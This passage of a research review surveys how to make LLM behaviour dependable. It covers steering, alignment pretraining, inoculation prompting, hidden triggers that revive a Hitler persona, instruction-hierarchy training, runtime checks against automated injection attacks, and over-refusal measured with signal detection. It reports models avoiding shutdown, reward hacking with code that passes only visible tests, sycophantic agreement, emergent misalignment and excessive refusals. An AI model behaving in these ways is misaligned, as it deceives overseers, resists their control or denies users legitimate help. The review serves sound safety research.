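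They then tried to change the outcome in Llama by steering. For each of four conflicts, such as JSON against plain English, they trained a probe and took the direction that separated the two outcomes. They averaged the four directions and added the result to the activations at layer 12. With broken outputs such as endless repetition excluded, steering raised the share of replies that followed the system message from 0.132 to 0.530, a shift of about 2.0 in log odds.

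The direction that best separated the outcomes worked poorly for steering, raising the share only to 0.156. A probe can use any feature that accompanies the outcome, including features that don't work for steering because changing them doesn't affect the reply.

The conflicts also differed in ways that the average of 0.530 doesn't show. If steering strengthened the system message's authority, it should help whichever requirement that message contained. It did so for bulleted against numbered lists and for "Hello" against "Greetings", where the share exceeded 0.65 in both directions. But when the system message asked for plain English and the user for JSON, the share reached 0.85, and when the requests were swapped, it stayed near zero. Past against present tense was similarly one-sided. In those two conflicts, steering may have favoured a format rather than a role. The automatic tense check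 was also too generous, since it counted at least one reply in the future tense as obeying a request for the present.

*Who is In Charge?* (2025) had earlier tried to restore the system message's authority and failed. Its steering vector strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed to prefer, whether it came from the system message or the user, and even random vectors increased compliance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' gains for lists and greetings are therefore the best evidence so far that steering can favour the system message whatever it asks for, but they come from two conflicts in one small model.

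## What makes a chosen behaviour dependable

A developer who wants a model to show one behaviour reliably can raise that behaviour's prior log odds, give its cue more weight, or change which cue it depends on. Steering can shift the prior, but it requires access to the network's activations. The developer can instead change the training data or the prompt, or check the model's answers.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

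In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model behaves like the AI systems portrayed in its training text. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

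The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown against the developers' wishes. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of them. The researchers kept the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before post-training.

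| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

On the covered questions, the documents about aligned AI lowered the log odds of the misaligned action by 2.1, while a similar number of documents about misaligned AI raised them by only 0.2. The size of the effect therefore depends on more than the number of documents added. Perhaps web text already contains so many stories about dangerous AI that adding more has little effect.

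All four versions then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the version trained with documents about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. That is still a difference of 1.7 in log odds. The version trained with documents about misaligned AI had been more misaligned than the ordinary one before post-training, but was less misaligned afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in post-training.

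Adding the documents about aligned AI late worked almost as well as including them throughout, and took about a tenth as many documents. After post-training, models chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time if the documents had appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end, compared with 13.2% if they had appeared throughout. This suggests that training recency can affect behaviour, but the late documents were also more concentrated, making up half of the text in that final stage.

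The added documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers trained each version only once, and the test measured single choices between two written options rather than behaviour over a long task.

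### Requesting the unwanted trait

Training data often teach a useful behaviour together with an unwanted one. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. They then added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and repeated the training from the original model. When tested without that prompt, the new model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

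Inoculation prompting works by adding a line to the training prompt that requests the unwanted trait, which makes the trait less surprising during training. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.001 without the line and 0.9 with it. The loss, which drives the changes to the weights, is 6.9 without the line and 0.1 with it, so training with the line puts little pressure on the weights to make Spanish more likely in general. The data also now contain Spanish only alongside a request for it, which lowers its conditional frequency when nobody has asked for it.

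The added line has to describe the trait. In tests with insecure code, a similar line that did not mention the code's flaws gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The line "You are Bob" then worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. This worked less well with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, reduced four other unwanted behaviours: code that passes only the visible test, reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies. Lines that strongly elicited the behaviour before training tended to give the best protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested.

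Small changes in wording could undo the benefit. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the line much less effective. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to. Some lines fail to elicit the trait at all. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this was common for harmful traits, perhaps because the models rejected the request, and that asking for a "villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

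### Clean results with hidden triggers

A trait that disappears from ordinary tests may still appear when the prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment, and applying three remedies.

The first mitigation was to dilute the insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Conditional frequency explains why dilution helped so little with the Python prompt. The harmless conversations reduced the overall share of insecure code, but nearly all the training examples that looked like code were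 still insecure.

The second remedy was to train on harmless conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the Python prompt had fallen to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Later training seems to have worked better than dilution, but the experiments were not designed to compare the two.

In one test of inoculation, the third remedy, researchers trained models on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the special format of the 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the line "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of replies when the line was absent. With the line restored, the rate was close to 100%, far higher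 than without inoculation.

Other sentences had a similar effect. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the Hitler persona back, although it means the opposite. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the persona appeared between 0% and 90% of the time across models that differed only in their random training seed. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied bad behaviour to an invented token, but the behaviour could still appear when the prompt did not contain it. Inoculation can therefore make a trait less common by default while a loosely defined set of cues can still trigger it.

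Inoculation has worked better in practice than these results might suggest. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them. Both features helped in smaller tests. With the inoculation line restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after learning from another model's answers and 11.6% after learning from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples and 3.1% when they kept it.

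*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) targets the remaining trigger with a further stage of training, which restores the inoculation line and teaches the model to answer as it would without the line.

### Why a small cue can call up a whole character

Training a model on insecure code also affects its views on other subjects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to write in the voices of many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. Someone who inserts security flaws without being asked is probably careless or malicious, while someone who does so on request may just be following instructions. This would explain both emergent misalignment and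 inoculation. It is also close to the Bayesian account, with characters in place of concepts.

Several findings support the idea. Researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no demonstrations of this. In GPT-4o, a pattern of activations that controls emergent misalignment also appears when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. Another pattern, which separates the Assistant from less helpful characters, already exists in base models, so post-training does not have to create it.

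Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, answered "No", and then contradicted itself again. Some nearly nonsensical strings make models obey requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model is trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any strange answer could count as a bad portrayal. The same problem arises if we decide which cue was salient only after seeing the answer.

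Post-training can also affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message which said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It gave a probability of 88% to the result leading to the harmless task and 1% to the other. The base model had no such preference across variants of the test. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers.

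Dubiński and colleagues' triggers are also hard to explain as the model inferring a character, because a character told never to adopt unexpected characters has no obvious reason to claim to be Hitler. That instruction shares words with the inoculation line, so part of the effect probably comes from matching words instead. Tice and colleagues' results are mixed. Documents about aligned AI made the model better behaved, as the theory predicts, but documents about misaligned AI did not make it worse after post-training when they were spread throughout pretraining.

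### Training on conflicts

Another approach is to strengthen the cue that should decide the behaviour. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow the system message when the user contradicts it. They started with system instructions that a program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections, and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with them, which produced 7,192 examples. The models reasoned about the two messages before answering and earned a reward for meeting the system message's requirement.

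The training prompts also included a reminder that the system message takes precedence. The reminder can help without any training, so the table separates its effect on scores for the conflicts in IHEval from the effect of training.

| Model | Reasoning only | With the reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
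| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

In the four smaller models, training raised the score with the reminder by 17 to 23 points. In the largest model, the reminder alone produced almost all the gain. Random rewards did not improve Qwen3-8B's score, so the gain did not come merely from more practice. Scores also rose when the system and user messages agreed, slightly in the Qwen models and by more than 20 points in Phi-4-mini, which suggests the models had not simply learned to ignore users.

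The training data contained no safety examples, but the models became better at following safety rules in the system message. Qwen3-14B, for instance, improved by 27.6 points on a set of harmful requests disguised as acceptable ones. However, Phi-4-mini became more vulnerable to injected instructions in one test, and performance declined slightly on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After training, the three smaller Qwen models still scored no higher than 66% on IHEval's conflicts.

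### Catching conflicts while the model runs

Kariyappa and Suh tried to repair hierarchy failures without further training. They used their finding that Gemma-4-31B could recognise a conflict even when its answer broke the rule. In the first method, a second copy of the model reads the conversation while the first answers and checks only whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the program discards the answer, adds a warning after the message and starts again. The warning makes the neglected rule explicit and recent. In the second method, the model reviews its own draft and rewrites it if it breaks a rule.

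Reviewing the draft worked best for formatting rules, reducing failures by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It can also catch cases where the model reasons correctly but writes the wrong answer. When there was no conflict, it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

Both methods were less effective against an automated attacker that could revise its message up to eight times. For GPT-5.3, the parallel check reduced successful attacks by 45% and the review of drafts by 30%. The parallel check detected nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so the model must have followed them despite the warning. The review of drafts usually missed the attacks that got past it. In ordinary safety tests, Claude's review also accepted many refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to keep secret.

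### Stricter prompts and better judgement

A developer can also write a stricter system prompt. If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) separated these possibilities with two measures from signal detection theory. A hit is a refusal of an unsafe request, and a false alarm is a refusal of a safe one.

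d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Discriminability, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c, measures bias, and a lower value means a greater tendency to refuse. The rates in this example are invented.

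| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The strict prompt raises refusals of unsafe requests by 10 points, but d′ is unchanged. If 50 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, the model now refuses 45 of them instead of 40. It also refuses 190 safe requests instead of 95. A test with only unsafe requests would make this look like a pure improvement.

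Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same pattern in 13 models. They compared vague safety prompts, prompts that stated explicit conditions, and prompts that also said what to do in uncertain cases. Across the three types, the average c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while the average d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The averages for the first and last types correspond to an increase in refusals from about 75% to 80% for unsafe requests and from about 4.6% to 5.8% for safe ones.

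The prompt's emphasis had a small effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 for prompts that favoured direct answers and 2.25 for those that asked for evidence. Differences between models were much larger. The three frontier models each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, compared with 850 for the others, so their individual results are much less certain. Another language model classified the answers and agreed with a human rater on 69% of a sample of 105.

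### The cost of resisting the prompt

The same measures apply to statements in a prompt if ignoring a falsehood counts as a hit and ignoring a true correction counts as a false alarm. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, GPT-5.5 followed false statements 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge, a hit rate of 94%. But the test contained no true corrections, such as a statement that Spain had since beaten Argentina, the world champions the model had learned about. If the model would have ignored 94% of those too, its d′ would be zero.

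How strongly a model should resist depends on how common falsehoods are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Under the assumptions behind d′ and c, the best criterion is

c = (1/d′) × log [(corrections / falsehoods) × (cost of ignoring a correction / cost of accepting a falsehood)]

Suppose d′ is 2 and there are 19 true corrections for every falsehood. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is 1.47. The model should ignore only 32% of falsehoods, because being stricter would make it reject too many corrections. If accepting a falsehood is ten times as harmful as rejecting a correction, the best c is 0.32. The model should then ignore 75% of falsehoods, but it will also ignore 9% of corrections. A model that reads web pages and one that takes updates from its developer therefore need different values of c.

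Raising d′ would reduce both kinds of mistake, but it requires information that distinguishes corrections from falsehoods, such as a reliable source label or a way to check the claim. Repeating "do not trust the document" does not add that information.

### Testing for the worst case

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to answer in English even if its earlier replies are in French. The developer can test this by varying four things separately.

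| What varies | Values | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 French replies | Total length |
| Length | 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens | Number of French replies |
| Order | Rule before or after the French replies | Wording and role |
| Wording | Four versions of the rule | Meaning |

Testing every combination gives 168 conditions. The trials with no French replies show whether the model can follow the rule at all. The developer also needs trials in which the rule changes and the assistant should switch to French, since a model that always answered in English would otherwise get a perfect score.

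An average over these conditions would depend heavily on which values the developer chose. The crossover point is more informative, but it can hide early failures, because behaviours with the same crossover can change at very different speeds. If the crossover is at 16 French replies, compliance might be below 95% after two replies or stay above 95% through the ninth. Reporting where compliance first falls below 95% and where it first falls below 50% would show the difference.

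The developer should also report the score for the worst condition separately, because users and attackers do not choose prompts at random. But the lowest of 168 scores will partly reflect bad luck. If each condition had 20 trials and a true compliance rate of 95%, two or three conditions would probably score 80% or lower by chance. The developer should therefore repeat the worst conditions with new trials and report those results.

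Some failures will appear only with cues that nobody thought to vary. Developers who know their training data can build prompts that resemble its riskiest parts, including any inoculation lines and sentences that share words with those lines. They should also test more than one training run where possible, because Dubiński and colleagues' otherwise identical models differed so much. Rare failures take many trials to detect. At a failure rate of 0.41%, the rate that remained after 10,000 harmless conversations, about two out of three tests with 100 trials would find no failures.
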